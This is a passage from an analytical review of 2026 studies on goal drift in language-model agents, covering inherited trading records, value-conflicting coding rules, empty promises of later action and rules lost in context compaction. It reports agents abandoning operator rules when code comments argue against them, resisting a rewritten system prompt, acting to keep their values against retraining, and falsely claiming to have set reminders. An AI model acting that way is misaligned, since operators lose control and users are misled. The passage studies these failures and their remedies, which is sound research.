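It was not enough in a harder test, where the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, but the other three models drifted more the longer they had spent on profit. The agents drifted much less when filler text of the same length replaced the profit phase, so the length of the record doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings, which suggests that agents copy patterns in the record. Most of the correlations behind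 this explanation were not statistically significant.

At the end, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. Models that had drifted further were more likely to name a goal that differed from the original. Their goals may have changed, but an agent that inferred its goal from its recent trades would give the same answer.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task with seven newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the goal was profit, these models hardly drifted over 30 quarters of pressure, while the older GPT-4o-mini still did.

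The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let it manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had been steady on their own, but now they generally drifted further in the direction GPT-4o-mini had taken. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a version with a long profit-free phase before the handover.

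The same network kept its goal with one record and lost it with another, so the record seems to have changed these models' behavior without changing any lasting preference. Most models in the longer version put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell their old holdings, which looks more like a failure to act on a goal than a change of goal.

A model can't predict that it will inherit a bad record of earlier work. But it could account for its tendency to continue whatever the record shows by comparing the record with the system prompt before acting. If it doesn't, anyone who controls that record can steer it without changing its instructions. Even without an adversary, an operator can lose out by letting a cheap model start a job that a better one finishes.

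The effect depends on the task. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room, where the system prompt ranked insured patients first and agents were pressured to rank patients by medical need instead. Nearly every model recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, though each test was run only five times. Drift here means treating the sickest patients first, so a low drift score isn't obviously good.

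Another of their tests resembles a correction by developers. A model managed the fund for profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. Like the hospital's agent, these two kept following an old plan after their goal changed, although they may not have noticed the edit. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that some models have acted to keep their present values when they learned that developers would retrain them, and this resembles foresight rather than naivety.

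### When an instruction conflicts with what the model already values

The trading task gave the models no obvious reason to prefer either goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) used instructions involving values that models acquire in training. They gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with a rule in the system prompt that favoured one value over another. One rule required the agent to pass on user records in full, because this helps later analysis, and the opposite rule required it to anonymise them. In half of the tests, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule. They ran each test ten times.

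GPT-5 mini never broke the rule to pass on full records when it saw no arguments against the rule, but broke it nearly every time when comments appealed to privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy, and neither model drifted much in the other direction. When the rule put speed above a security check, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke that rule, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in one run out of ten.

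Grok was the exception on privacy. When the rule required anonymous records and the comments contained arguments for fuller data, it sometimes passed on the full records and told the user so.

Saebo and colleagues conclude that the models hold some values more strongly than others, and that they abandon an instruction more readily when it conflicts with a strongly held value. On this reading, the comments activated a preference the agent already had, and repeated exposure added to the effect, but the agent's preferences did not change during the task. The comparison assumes that the comments were equally persuasive in both directions, though a warning about fines for a privacy breach may be more persuasive than a complaint about lost accuracy. Some rule-breaking was also probably not deliberate. GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly failed to follow a rule about storing passwords even without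 hostile comments, and a second model used to check for intentional violations detected none in those cases.

Some of the drift could count as learning. If a comment reports that the company's auditors have banned a practice, a careful employee might also stop, or at least ask. But the agent can't tell whether the comment is genuine, so someone who can add text to a project could get the agent to drop a legitimate instruction by appealing to a value it already has.

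An operator who checked only the first few tasks would miss much of this drift. None of these three studies asked agents at the start whether they would still be following their instructions at the end, so it is unknown whether the agents could have foreseen it. Nobody has shown that they were naive about it, though the poor forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar collected make that plausible.

### Promising to act while switched off

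A chatbot that promises to remind someone tomorrow may have no way to run then. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that neither the agent's tools nor its surrounding software can carry out.

This is an error in the agent's picture of itself, but it concerns ability. The naive ticket-holder can wait for the 15 on day 1 and turns out not to want to. The chatbot may want to send the reminder as much tomorrow as it does today, if it wants anything, but it won't run again until the user writes. Resolve wouldn't help it, and neither would a fine for breaking the promise. To avoid the error, it doesn't need to predict its later preferences. It only needs to know what software it is part of, so the error is already there to find when it makes the promise. (Tang and colleagues contrast this with work by Shi and colleagues,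 in which models broke public promises when it paid to do so. Those models could have kept their word, so they are more like the ticket-holder.)

Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions to four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 percent of their replies failed. In 37.2 percent the model made a promise it could not keep, and in 8.7 percent it claimed to have done something it had not, such as setting a reminder. The failure rate was much lower for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at 4.4 percent, mostly because it told users that it could not do what they asked. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own.

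The figure for the small models depends on the mix of requests. The researchers wrote about half of the requests from templates, and these led to failures about twice as often as requests taken from real voice-assistant commands. The judge also tended to mark acceptable replies as failures. Even after a correction based on human labels, at least 31.5 percent of the replies failed.

A tool that schedules later actions makes it possible to keep the promise, but only if the agent uses it. With a scheduler available, the small models failed in 14.8 percent of replies, and some still promised a reminder without setting one. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies:

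| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Increase in refusals of requests the agent could have met, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Order it to use the right tool or decline | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite faulty ones | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

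Tang and colleagues describe an empty commitment as a mismatch between what the model believes about its situation and what is true. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because a quarter of replies still failed under the first remedy, which stated the facts in the prompt. A model may have the right information and still promise to act tomorrow, perhaps because human assistants talk that way. The last remedy looks best, but its score may be inflated because the same checker picked out the faulty replies and scored the results. Rewriting also only stops the model from claiming that it has set a reminder or will set one, and doesn't set the reminder.

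The user bears the loss because he believes someone has taken care of the matter. A company could profit from this if customers who expect a call back stop pursuing their complaints, though Tang and colleagues don't study that possibility.

### Rules that disappear from the record

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the software that runs the agent replaces the older part of the record with a summary, which the agent usually writes. This is called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent loses that instruction unless it is also stored somewhere else.

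*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested compaction on models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One task was to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first compaction summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to touch, about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. Compacting the record earlier barely affected the task scores of the models with the longest contexts, so an operator who watched only the scores might not notice the missing rules.

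In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after losing it from their context. An agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. Seven models never broke the rule while it was still in their context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30 percent of runs. Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without a reminder.

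The agents' preferences don't seem to have changed. When Chen restored the missing rule to a summary that had led one model, GLM-5.1, to break it 60 percent of the time, the violations stopped. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which agents violated their restrictions in 87 percent of cases when the summary omitted them and in none when it kept them.

This kind of lapse is unusually easy to foresee, because an agent that writes its own summary will later have nothing else to go on. Like the woman eating spaghetti, who can expect to forget the meal, the agent can leave itself a note. Chen found that which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model read it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. If a summary leaves out the rule, anyone the rule was meant to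 stop may need only to ask again later.

### Tying the ropes from outside

Odysseus asked to be tied to the mast because he foresaw what he would want when he heard the Sirens. With language-model agents, the operator usually imposes the constraints, so the agent doesn't have to foresee what it will want. But most of the available commitment devices only remind the agent of its goal, and don't remove the options that would defeat that goal.

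The simplest device is a clear, fixed instruction, which nearly eliminated drift under pressure in Arike and colleagues' first test. Menon and colleagues found a more mixed effect when models took over a record that already showed drift. Telling the agent explicitly that it must use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held, let GPT-5-mini recover fully but made little difference to most other models. Saebo and colleagues also put their rules in the system prompt, and the agents still broke them.

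Fixed instructions work better against forgetting. Many systems leave the system prompt out of compaction, and Chen found no increase in violations for rules placed there. Violations of the same rules rose by 33 to 50 points when the rules arrived in a user's message, a stored memory or a tool's output. For those cases Chen proposes pinning, in which the software copies the rule back into the context word for word after each summary. Pinning brought violations back to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens (word fragments) each time. It did not make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the rule was simply left in the full record. Pinning only works for rules that someone can write down, and an operator who pins a mistaken rule has to remember to replace it.

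Operators can also restate the goal from time to time. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three older open models play customers in simulated conversations. At each turn, they measured how far the model's predictions of the next words diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to its goal. If D is the divergence at one turn, they estimated the change by the next turn as

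a + b × D

When b is negative, divergence tends to fall once it is high and settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns. Reminders also raised another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal by 0.2 to 0.6 points out of 5. Drift sometimes resumed after a reminder. The conversations were short, and much of the 20.4 may be the ordinary difference between two models, which no reminder would remove. Still, Dongre and colleagues found no sign that drift grows without limit.

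Asking an agent to commit seems to do less. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found that telling an agent to commit to a reasoning strategy made its behaviour less variable than adding filler text of the same length did, but found no evidence that it made the answers more accurate.

An outside check doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. Many systems check whether the agent has met its goal before accepting that it has finished. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the agent may have wasted a lot of work by then. Drift from the goal is hard to catch earlier, according to the paper, because each step looks reasonable by itself. The paper proposes training a second model to watch the agent as it works and correct it when it strays.

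In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026), ordinary code stores the agent's plan and shows it to the model at each step of a puzzle game. Agents with this store never abandoned their plan, while agents without it departed from the plan at every scored step. But there were only three runs of each kind, all on one game, and one of the runs without the store produced no score. The agents without the store also never saw the plan they were scored against, so their failure to follow it is hardly surprising. Keeping to the plan did not win the game either, since no agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs.
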